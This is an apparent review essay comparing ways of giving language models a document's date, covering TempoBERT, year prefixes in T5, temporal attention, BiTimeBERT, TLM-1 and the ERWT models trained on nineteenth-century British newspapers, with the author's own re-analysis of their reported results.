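The second task was to predict when someone wrote a sentence. TempoBERT needs no extra classifier for this, because it can fill in a blank time token. Archives could use these predictions to estimate dates for undated documents, and search engines could use them to sort results by period. Rosin and colleagues took 10,000 sentences a year from the *New York Times* for 1981–2020, averaging 22 tokens each, then trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest.

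| Model | Right decade (of 4) | Right year (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 2.5% |
| Best of five simpler classifiers | 48.62% | 7.35% |
| BERT fine-tuned to date sentences, 10% of the training data | 49.81% | 6.38% |
| The same, 50% of the data | 52.98% | 8.71% |
| The same, all of the data | 53.08% | 9.67% |
| TempoBERT | 52.71% | 9.24% |

TempoBERT did almost as well as a BERT trained only for this task. Many sentences contain no evidence of their year, which helps explain the low accuracy of 9%. For example, nothing in "He declined to comment" indicates whether it was written in 1994 or 1995.

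The comparison with the simpler classifiers is less reliable. For three of them, the reported F1 averaged over the four decades is about 16%, although their accuracies are 47% to 49%. If the decades are equally common in the test set, as the sampling implies, an accuracy of 47% requires an average F1 of at least 31%. Either those F1 scores are wrong or the test set was not balanced.

Whole articles contain more clues than sentences, but historical ones are still hard to date. *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* tests models, though not TempoBERT, on articles from the London *Times* for 1785–2009. The OCR text of these articles has an average error rate above 30% for the years up to 1932. Plain BERT, fine-tuned to date the articles, predicted the exact year 15.8% of the time, with an average error of 45 years. The model that predicted the exact year most often, which had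 also been trained to date *New York Times* articles, did so 19.9% of the time, with an average error of 42 years.

Such large errors arise partly because the models treat years as unrelated labels during training, so the loss doesn't depend on how far off a wrong answer is. For a text from 1860, an answer of 1861 is penalised as much as an answer of 1990. TempoBERT's time tokens have the same limitation, because the method doesn't mark 1860 and 1861 as neighbours.

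### How often to hide the date

The rate $p_{TM}$ determines how often the model trains on each prediction. Training masks the date in $0.8\,p_{TM}$ of the passages and replaces it with a wrong date in $0.1\,p_{TM}$, so the right date remains visible in $1 - 0.9\,p_{TM}$. If training treats the time token like any other token, $p_{TM}$ is 15%.

| Rate of selecting the time token | Right date visible | Date blanked out | Accuracy, decades |
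|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 32.38% |
| 15%, as for ordinary tokens | 86.5% | 12% | 49.50% |
| 90%, separate process | 19% | 72% | 52.71% |

(The last accuracy is from the main experiment, so the training settings may differ.)

When training never hid the date, the model got no practice at predicting it, and its accuracy was not far above chance. Accuracy rose as the date was hidden more often. However, a separate masking process for dates at 10% did better than the ordinary process at 15%, although it selected the date less often. One possible reason is that the separate process draws its random replacements only from other dates, which are more plausible than a random word.

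On the Liverpool posts, results improved as the time-masking rate rose from 0 to 30%. Without time-masking, the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.26. If those figures use time-diff, as TempoBERT's main Liverpool result does, the low correlation is unsurprising, because time-diff depends entirely on predicting dates.

The best masking rate for dating texts may be a bad choice for predicting words. At 90%, the model sees the right date in fewer than one passage in five, so it gets little practice at using a date to interpret the text, which is the skill that matters for historical documents with known dates. Rosin and colleagues didn't test how the rate affects word prediction.

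### What happens to word prediction

Ranking changed words and dating sentences show that TempoBERT has learned something about time, but these tests don't measure whether time-masking restores the performance that models lose on historical documents. That would require testing whether supplying the date helps the model fill gaps in an 1860 newspaper, classify its articles or find names in them.

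Tang and colleagues came closer by measuring how well several models predict hidden words, though only on recent text. Each of their four collections has text from an earlier and a later period, such as restaurant reviews from 2010 and 2020. All the perplexities below are for unseen text from the later period.

| Model | Yelp reviews | Reddit posts | Scientific papers | Ciao product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
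| BERT, no further training | 15.1 | 25.3 | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| BERT, continued pretraining on the earlier period | 5.5 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TempoBERT, both periods with dates | 5.5 | 12.6 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| BERT, continued pretraining on the later period | 4.7 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

On all four collections, TempoBERT did worse than a plain BERT with continued pretraining on the target period. On the Reddit posts, it did worse even than a BERT trained on the wrong period. Sharing what is constant across periods therefore had no visible benefit here.

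TempoBERT might have done better with other training settings. A single model is most likely to help when each period has too little text to train on alone. The experiment didn't include a model trained on both periods without dates, so it can't separate the effect of the time token from the effect of mixing the periods. Beelen and van Strien made that comparison on nineteenth-century newspapers, where they applied time-masking and also tried other metadata.

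## What other ways are there to give a model the date?

TempoBERT receives the date as a special token in front of the passage and is trained to predict that token when it is masked. Other researchers have added the year to the passage as ordinary text, built it into the network's attention mechanism, or trained a model to predict dates without giving it any as input.

### The year as ordinary text

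In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put a string such as "year: 2014" in front of each sentence. They used T5, a model that fills gaps in text. Training never hides the prefix, so the model learns to predict words from a date, but not to predict the date itself. The prefix needs no new tokens, so a user can type a year that never appeared as a prefix in training, whereas TempoBERT has no token for such a year.

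Their main concern was facts that expire. A model trained on a decade of undated news learns that Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid and also for Juventus, and it splits its probability between them. Dhingra and colleagues built a test called TempLAMA from 50,310 statements of this kind, each with a gap and a year. They also hid names and dates in news articles from 2010 to 2020. They trained only on 2010–18, in three ways:

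| Training | TempLAMA F1, 2010–18 | TempLAMA F1, 2019–20 | News F1, 2010–18 | News F1, 2019–20 | News perplexity, 2010–18 | News perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| One model, year in front | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 13.6 |
| Nine models, one per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 | 13.6 | 23.3 |

(For 2019–20, the last row uses the 2018 model.)

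Giving the model the year improved every measure slightly. Without it, the model tended to give the most newsworthy answer. When asked what position Theresa May held in 2014, it answered Prime Minister, while the model given the year correctly answered Home Secretary. The nine separate models did best on news from their own years, probably because news is full of short-lived facts. But each had less text to learn from, and their perplexity was worse.

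The benefit also depended on model size. On TempLAMA, adding the year raised the score of an 11-billion-parameter T5 from 28.4 to 30.5, but the smallest version, which is about the size of BERT, scored 20.5 with the year and 20.7 without it.

None of the models could predict facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019–20 because it kept more of the answers that were still true. Its confidence was also more reasonable. As the year in the prefix moved from 2019 to 2029, its confidence in its 2018 answers fell faster for facts that had changed before. But after about 2022, its confidence also fell for facts that should never change, such as the location of a landmark, though that test had only 86 questions.

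Historians need a model to work on years before its training data. Dhingra and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but we can work out the scores from a second experiment, in which they trained on 2004–18 and reported the change in each score. The models trained only on 2010–18 must have scored 28.5 without dates and 31.1 with them on news from 2004–09. This 2.6-point gap is larger than the gap on the training years (1.5) or on later news (1.7). The result is encouraging, but T5's original web training text probably contained plenty about 2004–09 that the prefix could help the model use, and it would have contained much less from 1830.

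Dates also reduced the training needed to update the model. When Dhingra and colleagues added news from 2019, the dated model needed 10,000 further training steps to match one retrained for 300,000, with little loss on older news. The undated model learned the new facts but got worse on the old ones. A library that digitises its newspapers a few decades at a time might benefit in the same way.

### The date inside attention

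Rosin and Radinsky left the text alone and changed how the network calculates attention. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,\dfrac{T^{\mathsf T}T}{\lVert T\rVert}\,K^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Without the middle fraction, this is ordinary attention. Each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ is a vector calculated from one token. Multiplying a token's row in $Q$ (its query) by another token's row in $K$ (its key) gives a score for how much the other token should influence it. The softmax turns these scores into the weights for the weighted sum described earlier, which adds up the rows of $V$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of each query and key, keeps the scores from becoming too large.

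The new matrix $T$ has one row per token, calculated from a learned vector for that token's date. Dividing by its norm, $\lVert T\rVert$, again limits the size of the scores. The date therefore affects the score between every pair of words, whereas a time token only adds one more term to the weighted sum.

It is not clear exactly what the method does, because Rosin and Radinsky's explanation doesn't match this formula. All the words in a passage normally share one date vector $t$. The formula then gives words $i$ and $j$ a score proportional to

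$$(q_i\cdot t)(k_j\cdot t)$$

This reduces each query and each key to a single number, which would discard most of what BERT had learned about which words go together. Elsewhere the paper describes the method as multiplying the ordinary score, $q_i\cdot k_j$, by a factor for each pair of dates. In that case, the date would only change how strongly attention concentrates on the highest-scoring words. The published code should show which version was used.

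They tested the method on ranking words by semantic change, with TempoBERT as the prefix model. The German data compares 1800–1899 with 1946–1990. Each cell gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation with human judgements:

| Language | Target words | Time token in front | Temporal attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37 | 0.538, 0.467 | 0.620, 0.520 | 0.655, 0.548 |
| Latin | 40 | 0.485, 0.512 | 0.556, 0.556 | 0.541, 0.508 |
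| German | 48 | 0.592, 0.582 | 0.767, 0.763 | 0.645, 0.682 |

(Another table in the same paper gives 0.661 and 0.565 for temporal attention in Latin.)

Only the German gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. The German correlation of 0.767, measured on 48 words, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.86, and the lower end is just above the score with a time token. The English interval, roughly 0.37 to 0.79, easily includes the corresponding score.

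The English gain also may not have come from learning about time. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was one billionth for English, below the range Rosin and Radinsky list trying. Unless this is a misprint, 6,300 steps would have changed each weight by only a few millionths, and the new date weights would have stayed close to their random starting values. A version with 4% of the parameters also scored 0.703, higher than the full model.

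Temporal attention needs a date for every text and has no way to predict one. Rosin and Radinsky left text dating and other tasks to future work.

### Dates mentioned in the text

An article has a date of writing, but it may also mention other dates. Wang, Jatowt and colleagues (2023), in *BiTimeBERT*, give the example of a 2007 news story about a murder conviction from 1993. They continued BERT's pretraining on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987–2007, with two objectives:

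1. Fill in hidden words, with a preference for time expressions. Training hides 30% of expressions such as "1993" and "last December", then hides other tokens until it reaches BERT's usual 15%.
2. Predict the month of publication from the vector that BERT produces for the whole passage.

BiTimeBERT predicts the month of publication and never takes it as an input, so a librarian who already knows a newspaper's date has no special place to enter it.

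A comparison after a shorter training run shows what each objective contributed. The figures are the share of articles that the models placed in the right year, after further training on labelled examples:

| Continued pretraining | *New York Times*, 1987–2007 | London *Times*, 1785–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hidden words | 37.0% | 14.4% |
| Time expressions hidden more often | 39.9% | 15.0% |
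| Predicting the month only | 49.9% | 15.6% |
| Both objectives | 56.1% | 18.5% |

Training BiTimeBERT to date modern American news helped it a lot on other news of that kind, but much less on two centuries of badly scanned British news. With full training, it reached 19.0% accuracy on the London *Times*, about three points more than plain BERT, with an average error of 40 years.

The successor, BiTimeBERT 2.0, is the model mentioned earlier that most often dated these articles to the right year. To train it, Wang, Jatowt and Cai (2024) also hid words such as *before* and *during*, and removed sentences without time expressions from the training text. This cut training from 80 hours to 38 on one graphics processor.

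They added a third objective, which trains the model to detect when a person's name has been swapped for another. Each replacement name comes from articles published in the same month, so the model can't detect the swap from the period alone. This seems to teach the model which people belong in which stories more than when they were in the news. Even so, adding the objective raised accuracy in dating *Times* articles from 16.1% to 18.3% in a short training run.

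The newer model did worse than the original on some tests. Its average error on the London *Times* was two years larger, and its accuracy on the *New York Times* was 54.5%, down from 58.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original had an advantage there because it had trained on more articles about the same events.

On English semantic change, the two models had Pearson correlations of 0.616 and 0.632, compared with 0.538 for TempoBERT under the same scoring method. With only 37 words, these differences are too small to rank the models, but the results suggest that a time token isn't essential for this task.

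### TLM-1: predicting words and dates together

Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, return to TempoBERT's design and try to make it work for general use. Their model, TLM-1, continues the training of Ettin, a recent masked language model with 400 million parameters. It has a time token for each year and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{date}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}$$

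Training selects the date for prediction 90% of the time. In TempoBERT, the date counts as one of the passage's tokens, so its weight in the loss is under 1% for a 128-token passage. Duderstadt and Helm found that they had to weight the date much more heavily for TLM-1 to date documents well.

The word loss also differs, in that training hides runs of up to four neighbouring tokens. This is because a rare word splits into several tokens, all of which must be hidden to query the model about that word. TempoBERT avoided the problem by adding the words under study to its vocabulary, which works only if researchers know in advance which words they want to study.

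The training text is the *Corpus of Contemporary American English*, which covers 1990–2019. Duderstadt and Helm left out blogs and other web pages, all of which came from 2012, and kept about 750 million words of speech, fiction, journalism, academic writing and subtitles. The model therefore has 30 time tokens, one for each year. It was not trained on historical text, but the same method could be applied to a dated historical collection.

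TLM-1 correctly fills in 54% of hidden words and 70% of hidden years. Duderstadt and Helm report these figures alongside training curves and mention no separate test set, so accuracy on new documents may be lower.

#### The Bayesian query

TLM-1 filled the blank in "President ___ made a speech today" with *Obama*, whatever year it was given. The date token evidently had too little effect to override the other associations the model had learned. Duderstadt and Helm attribute this either to Ettin's undated training text or to an imbalance in their own training text.

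Their solution relies on the model's skill at dating text instead. Let $c$ be the sentence with its gap, $f$ a word that could fill it, and $t$ the year. The probability of the word and the year together can be written in two ways:

$$P(f,t\mid c) = P(f\mid c,t)\,P(t\mid c) = P(t\mid f,c)\,P(f\mid c)$$

Dividing by $P(t\mid c)$ gives Bayes' rule:

$$P(f\mid c,t) = \frac{P(t\mid f,c)}{P(t\mid c)}\,P(f\mid c)$$

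The last factor is the probability of the word when the year is unknown, and it introduces the bias towards *Obama*. Duderstadt and Helm replace this factor with $1/k$ for each of $k$ plausible words and zero for all others. They estimate $P(t\mid f,c)$ by filling in the word and hiding only the date, and $P(t\mid c)$ by hiding both the word and the date.

Within any one year, $P(t\mid c)$ and $1/k$ are the same for every candidate. If the candidates' probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, both cancel:

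$$\tilde P(f\mid c,t) = \frac{P(t\mid f,c)}{\sum_{f'}P(t\mid f',c)}$$

In other words, the query fills the gap with each candidate, asks how likely each completed sentence is to come from year $t$, and compares the answers. Here is an example for 1995, with invented probabilities in the first two columns:

| Name | Probability without a year | Probability of 1995 given the name | Result with the original bias | Result with equal starting probabilities |
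|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | 0.90 | 0.002 | 50% | 4% |
| Bush | 0.05 | 0.010 | 14% | 18% |
| Clinton | 0.03 | 0.040 | 33% | 70% |
| Trump | 0.02 | 0.005 | 3% | 9% |

With equal starting probabilities for the top four names, TLM-1's answers did follow the presidents' terms. The calculation also corrects for some unevenness in the training data, because if the model overestimates a year's probability by the same factor for every candidate, that factor cancels.

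A drawback of this correction is that the result no longer measures how often writers used a word. A rare word that appears only in recent text can outrank a common word that appears throughout. The bias can also return through the choice of candidates, which usually come from the model's top guesses when it isn't given a date. A word that was common in the past but is rare now may therefore never be considered. That would be a serious problem with Victorian text, unless a historian chose the candidates by hand.

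The direct query's failure fits the earlier concern about hiding the date so often. Duderstadt and Helm also suspect that hiding it less often would improve these predictions but make the model worse at dating text, though they didn't test this.

They also used the Bayesian query to look for social trends. For "I am generally ___ about the future", *happy* and *comfortable* became less likely between 1990 and 2019, while *concerned* and *cautious* became more likely. They conclude that Americans grew more pessimistic. But they started with 25 candidate words and showed the five most strongly correlated with time, so some trends were almost certain to appear. Their explanations also go well beyond the data. They link the decline of *young* in "The United States is a ___ country" to an ageing population, although a "young country" usually means a recently founded one.

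#### Measuring changed meanings

Duderstadt and Helm used TLM-1 to detect semantic change by comparing which words could replace a target word in different periods. They took 1,000 uses of each target word, hid the word, and ran the Bayesian query on ten likely substitutes. They then averaged the results within each period. For *cell*, the substitutes included *tissue* and *cage* in the 1990s, and later *flip* and *camera*, from phrases about phones.

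They drew a network linking each period to its substitutes and calculated its modularity, which is high when the network divides into separate groups. If early and late periods fall into different groups, the word's use has probably changed. For 50 words that had gained a new sense, such as *tweet* and *cloud*, the 95% interval for the median modularity was 0.181 to 0.232. For 20 words assumed to be stable, the interval was 0.010 to 0.027.

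The separation is clear, but the test is easy because the stable words were the numbers from *one* to *twenty*, whose likely substitutes are mostly other numbers. It included no everyday nouns such as *chairman*, which can keep the same meaning while their likely substitutes go in or out of fashion. The test also didn't compare TLM-1 with any other model, so it doesn't show whether the new training method is an improvement.

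#### The curve formed by the time tokens

All 30 time tokens started training with the same vector, and the loss treated the years as unrelated labels. After training, the tokens' vectors lay along a curve in roughly chronological order. Duderstadt and Helm reduced the curve to one dimension and compared its order with the calendar using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.98, so only four or five of the 435 pairs of years were in the wrong order.

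So a model can learn from the training text alone that 1994 is close to 1995, presumably because text from neighbouring years is similar. This partly answers the earlier objection to separate time tokens, though the model needs enough text from every year.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, note that years form a smooth curve even in language models without time tokens. They prove that structures like this arise in word-embedding models when two dates appear together with a frequency that depends only on the interval between them. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, used ready-made embeddings to put American presidential speeches from 1988–2019 into a fairly accurate order. They did this simply by measuring how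 far each speech lay along the direction from the early speeches to the late ones.

Duderstadt and Helm take the curve as evidence that TLM-1 reconstructs how language changes. The curve shows that the model learned the order of the years, but it doesn't show that supplying a year usefully changes the model's predictions. When they asked the model directly, its answer was *Obama* for every year.

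They also suggest extending the curve to forecast future language. Filling gaps between periods seems more realistic, and Nylund and colleagues did something similar in 2024 with the weights of whole models. According to *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), Nylund's team trained models on different periods and extracted a "time vector" from each. Neighbouring periods had similar vectors, and blending them produced a model for a period in between. This might help an archive with plenty of text from the 1830s and 1850s but little from the 1840s.

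### Left-to-right models

Most of these designs use masked models. A time token is harder to use in a left-to-right model, which predicts each word only from the words before it. Such a model can't use a passage to predict a date placed at the start, or use a date placed at the end to predict the passage. Duderstadt and Helm leave this problem open. One possible solution is to train on some passages with the date first and others with it last.

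*TiMoE* (2025) trains separate sub-models on text from different periods. When a question has a date, the system switches off every sub-model trained on later text. On dated questions, it scored about 3% higher than models of similar size that were given the date only in their prompts, including versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. Those models were also trained on different text, so the gain may not come entirely from the switching. The design would suit historical work because the answer to a question dated 1860 couldn't draw on anything written later, but each period would need enough text to train its own sub-model.

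None of these studies tested whether supplying a date improves word prediction in nineteenth-century text. The tests that go back that far measured semantic change or the dating of documents and events.

| Design | Where the date enters | Can the model infer a missing date? | Does the network's structure change? | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempoBERT | Special token before the text | Yes | No, only new tokens | Semantic change; dating sentences |
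| T5 with a year prefix | Ordinary text before the sentence | Not trained to | No | Expiring facts and news, 2004–20 |
| Temporal attention | Attention scores | No | Yes | Semantic change in English, German and Latin |
| BiTimeBERT and 2.0 | Only as a prediction target | Yes | Only extra output layers | Dating articles and events; semantic change |
| TLM-1 | Special token before the text | Yes | No, only new tokens | Semantic change and word trends, 1990–2019 |
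| *TiMoE* | Choice of sub-models | Not tested | Yes | Dated questions |

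## Did dates and other metadata improve a model of nineteenth-century newspapers?

Beelen and van Strien tested this in a 2022 working paper. They continued DistilBERT's pretraining on old British newspapers, once without metadata and seven times with it, and measured how well the models predicted other passages from the same newspapers. Adding the year improved the predictions slightly, but far less than the newspaper training itself did.

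### A collection dominated by one newspaper

The text came from Heritage Made Digital, a newspaper digitisation project. Its nine titles contain about 1.9 billion tokens. *The Sun* alone supplies 62% of them, and London papers together supply 88%.

| Political label | Titles | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | *The Sun*, *The Express* | 74% |
| Conservative | *The Liverpool Standard*, *National Register*, *The Press* | 10% |
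| None | *The Star*, *Colored News* | 9% |
| Neutral | *The Northern Daily Times* | 3% |
| Radical | *The Statesman* | 3% |

Each label covers so few titles that it nearly identifies the paper. For example, the only paper labelled "Radical" is *The Statesman*, so a model can use the label to predict that paper's usual subjects, stock phrases and typical scanning errors, as well as its politics.

To save time, Beelen and van Strien used a random quarter of the articles, about half a billion tokens. They lowercased the text and, because the OCR was too poor to split it into sentences, cut it into hundred-word pieces. They trained each model on the text for one pass.

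*ERWT//PEA Language Models*, the code repository of Living with Machines, the research project behind the models, lists 5.2 million pieces of articles for training and 0.6 million for testing. It doesn't record whether all the pieces of an article were put in the same set. If they weren't, some test passages come from articles that the models had trained on. That would inflate the test scores of every model trained on the newspapers, and could especially help a model guess a passage's date.

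### Eight models

The method extends TempoBERT's time-masking to other metadata. Beelen and van Strien called the models given a year ERWT (Encoder Representations with Time; *erwt* is Dutch for "pea") and those given a political label PEA (Political Enhanced representAtions).

| Model | Metadata before each passage | Type of token | Rate of selecting the metadata for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
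| HMDistilBERT (text-only) | None | – | – |
| ERWT | Year | Ordinary | 15% |
| ERWT-st | Year | Special | 15% |
| ERWT-25 | Year | Ordinary | 25% |
| ERWT-75 | Year | Ordinary | 75% |
| PEA | Politics | Ordinary | 15% |
| PEA-st | Politics | Special | 15% |
| PEA-TM | Year, politics and place | Ordinary | 25% |

The text-only model is the most important one for judging the metadata because it trained on the same passages as the others. Comparing it with ERWT measures the effect of adding the year, and comparing it with the original DistilBERT measures the effect of continued pretraining.

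DistilBERT already had an ordinary token for *1850*, for example, and its original pretraining had linked that token to other years and to events. It had to learn special tokens, like those in TempoBERT, from the newspapers alone. This probably explains why ERWT-st, which used special tokens, was worse at predicting words and dates, though it also used a different separator between the year and the text.

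The choice between *his* and *her* before *Majesty* shows what the year can do. When Beelen and van Strien hid the pronoun in a sentence from the *Cheltenham Chronicle* of 1866, the model's top answer was *her* with 1860 in front and *his* with 1810 in front. Beelen and van Strien, in *ERWT*, the notes published with the model, give probabilities for a similar sentence:

| Year in front | Sentence | Top answer | Probability |
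|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | We received a letter from ___ Majesty | his | 85% |
| 1850 | We received a letter from ___ Majesty | her | 82% |

Victoria became queen in 1837, so both answers are right. Unlike TLM-1 with *Obama*, ERWT used the date to choose the right word. However, this word appears constantly in the training text and changes only once. It is also a hand-picked example, and few words depend so heavily on the year.

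### How much better were the predictions?

For a broader test, Beelen and van Strien calculated pseudo-perplexity on 2,500 passages of 64 tokens and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. They kept the year visible but didn't score it, so an easily predicted prefix can't have lowered the result, as it may have in Levchenko's experiment with prompts.

The formula printed in the working paper has the minus sign and the division outside the exponential, which would make every score a negative number close to zero. The reported scores are positive and normal in size, so they presumably come from the standard formula given earlier.

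| Model | 64 tokens | Change from text-only | 128 tokens | Change from text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DistilBERT | 354.40 | – | 229.19 | – |
| HMDistilBERT (text-only) | 32.94 | – | 25.72 | – |
| ERWT | 31.49 | −4.4% | 24.97 | −2.9% |
| ERWT-st | 31.69 | −3.8% | 25.03 | −2.7% |
| ERWT-25 | 30.97 | −6.0% | 24.59 | −4.4% |
| ERWT-75 | 31.02 | −5.8% | 24.63 | −4.2% |
| PEA | 31.63 | −4.0% | 25.58 | −0.5% |
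| PEA-st | 31.65 | −3.9% | 25.59 | −0.5% |

The two gains are easier to compare in bits, where one bit corresponds to halving the perplexity. On the shorter passages, continued pretraining without metadata saved

$$\log_2\frac{354.40}{32.94} \approx 3.43 \text{ bits per token}$$

and adding the year, in the best version, saved a further

$$\log_2\frac{32.94}{30.97} \approx 0.09 \text{ bits per token}$$

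About 97% of the total improvement therefore came from the newspapers, and under 3% from the year. On the longer passages, the year saved only about 0.06 bits, perhaps because they contain more clues to their date.

These conversions are rough because Beelen and van Strien averaged the scores of individual passages. The standard deviation was about twice the mean, so a few very badly predicted passages strongly affect the average. Suppose nine passages score 12 and a tenth scores 220, for an average of 32.8. If adding the year lowers only the tenth score, to 200, the average falls by 6%, even though the other nine haven't improved. An average of the scores' logarithms would have been more informative.

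Taken at face value, 0.09 bits per token adds up to 5.7 bits over a 64-token passage. Suppose that a model without dates gives *his* and *her* equal probabilities before *Majesty*. Raising the correct word's probability to 82% or 85% saves about 0.7 or 0.8 bits, so the average passage would need seven or eight such words to account for the gain. Most passages have far fewer, so the year must also help in less obvious ways.

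The year may help the model identify the newspaper. Papers opened and closed at different times, and each had its own layout, subjects and scanning problems. The PEA results on short passages fit this explanation, since a political label reduced perplexity almost as much as a year did at the same masking rate (4.0% against 4.4%). But on the longer passages, the label helped much less than the year. A model trained with the newspaper's title in front of each passage would have been a useful comparison.

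Beelen and van Strien also didn't report scores with the year wrong or hidden. If ERWT predicted a passage from 1860 just as well with 1810 in front of it, its advantage would have to come from something it learned in training, not the date supplied with the passage. The *Majesty* example suggests that the date matters for some words, but doesn't show how much of the 6% it explains.

The differences between the text-only model and the ERWT models were statistically significant in a test that compares the models passage by passage. This is good evidence that these particular trained models differ. But each version was trained only once, so the test can't measure how much the scores would vary with a different random starting point. A difference as small as 30.97 against 31.02 could easily reverse with retraining.

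TempoBERT left open whether frequently hiding the date during training makes a model worse at using it to predict words. Comparing ERWT models with different masking rates helps with this question. If training followed BERT's usual masking rule, the right year was visible in only about a third of ERWT-75's training passages. ERWT-75 still predicted words about as well as ERWT-25, and slightly better than the version that hid the year least. So frequent masking doesn't seem to do much harm, at least up to 75%.

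### Did the year protect against scanning errors?

Beelen and van Strien suggested that metadata might make a model more robust to OCR noise. They fitted a regression to the scores of the 64-token passages:

$$\mathrm{PPPL}_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{OCR}_i + \text{decade}_i + \text{politics}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mathrm{OCR}_i$ is the scanning software's average confidence in the article, from 0 to 1. For the text-only model, $\beta$ was −264.9, so an article with a confidence of 1 would have a perplexity 264.9 points lower than one with a confidence of 0. For ERWT-25, $\beta$ was closer to zero, at −250.5, which suggested that its predictions depended less on scan quality.

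However, the coefficient would shrink even if the year helped equally with clean and noisy text. If a model multiplies every passage's perplexity by the same factor $c$, the regression multiplies every coefficient by $c$ too. ERWT-25 had 94.0% of the text-only model's average perplexity, so an equal proportional improvement everywhere would give a coefficient of

$$-264.9 \times \frac{30.97}{32.94} \approx -249.1$$

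The same calculation is possible for the other versions:

| Model | OCR coefficient expected from an equal proportional improvement | Reported OCR coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| ERWT | −253.3 | −253.2 |
| ERWT-st | −254.9 | −255.0 |
| ERWT-25 | −249.1 | −250.5 |
| ERWT-75 | −249.5 | −250.4 |

The match is close, though the two models with the most masking were slightly more sensitive to scan quality than expected. The results therefore give no reason to think that the year helps especially with OCR noise. Beelen and van Strien also found statistically significant changes in the coefficients, but an equal proportional improvement could produce these too.

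The regression shows that scan quality matters much more than the year. By its estimate, raising OCR confidence by less than one percentage point would lower the text-only model's perplexity as much as adding the year did. This estimate is rough because perplexity doesn't change linearly with confidence, but a library choosing between improving its scans and training a model with dates would probably gain more from better scans.

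### Did it help the radical press?

The same regression seemed to show that metadata made the model fairer to under-represented newspapers. With scan quality and decade held constant, the text-only model's perplexity was 60.5 points higher on radical passages than on neutral and unlabelled ones. With ERWT-25, the gap was 55.9 points, which is 7.6% smaller.

An equal proportional improvement would have reduced the gap to 56.9, so the extra benefit for the radical press was about one point, which is too little to support a claim about fairness. Radical passages make up about 3% of the collection, which would be around 80 of the 2,500 tested, and they all come from *The Statesman*.

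A shortage of training text may not explain the gap. In the text-only model, the gap was 36.7 points for liberal passages and 37.6 for conservative ones, although the collection has seven times as much liberal text. Both kinds of passage were harder to predict than those from neutral and unlabelled papers, which together supply only 12% of the tokens. The subjects a paper covered, or scanning problems that the software's confidence score missed, may matter more than how much of its text the model trained on.

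### Guessing the year

Like TempoBERT, ERWT can also estimate when a passage appeared. Beelen and van Strien hid the year in front of 10,000 unseen passages and took the model's most probable answer. They repeated the test after deleting years mentioned in the passages, and then on badly scanned articles from before 1830, also without years. The table gives the average error in years:

| Method | Random sample | Years deleted | Before 1830, badly scanned |
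|---|---|---|---|
| Random year, weighted by frequency in training | 19.5 | – | 32.3 |
| Most common year in training | 13.9 | – | 33.5 |
| ERWT | 8.2 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| ERWT-st | 9.4 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| ERWT-25 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| ERWT-75 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

All four models clearly beat both simple methods on the random sample, and more masking gave better estimates, as it had for TempoBERT. Deleting the years barely changed the errors, so the models must have relied mostly on other clues, some of which are mentions of events. Given "The Schleswig war is a matter of great concern", the model predicted 1864, the year Prussia and Austria invaded Schleswig, with a probability of 49%.

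The results on badly scanned text are less impressive than they look, because the simple methods do badly mainly by guessing years after 1830. When Beelen and van Strien restricted these methods to years before 1830, always guessing the most common year gave an average error of 4.5 years, better than any ERWT model. That comparison is harsh on ERWT, whose guesses were not restricted in the same way.

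Oddly, three of the four models had smaller errors on these bad scans than on the random sample without years. The narrow range of dates probably helps, since a model that identifies a text as early will have a small error if it predicts a date around 1815. But poor scanning may also be a sign of an early date, and testing well-scanned passages from the same years would show how much the models rely on it.

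ERWT's average error of six years also depends on how hard the task is. The date predictor built for *Chronologic* has an average error of 16.7 years on texts from 1831–1930, but it chooses among dates from 1680 to 2040 and handles many kinds of writing. ERWT's task covered only about seventy years and nine newspapers.

### Politics and living machines

The PEA models can predict a newspaper's political label in the same way. Beelen and van Strien scored them with macro F1, which gives the F1 scores of the five labels equal weight so that the liberal majority doesn't dominate the result. PEA scored 0.474, compared with 0.198 for random guessing. PEA-TM, which also had the year and place, scored 0.475.

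They suspected that many passages contained no sign of politics, so they tried again with passages that mentioned liberals, conservatives or Tories. To their surprise, PEA's score hardly changed, at 0.469. These passages should have been easier if the model had mainly learned to recognise political opinions, so it may have learned to recognise the newspapers instead.

Scanning errors could be one of the clues. In *Whose news?*, Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) looked for words that distinguish Liberal from Conservative newspapers in the British Newspaper Archive, a much larger collection. Among the words most typical of Liberal newspapers, 42.5% were OCR errors, such as "etreet" and "yeeterday", compared with 1.5% for Conservative ones. They suggest that Liberal newspapers may have been printed on poorer paper, and they found a similar contrast between cheap and expensive titles. If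 the same is true of the newspapers behind PEA, their political labels also partly indicate scan quality.

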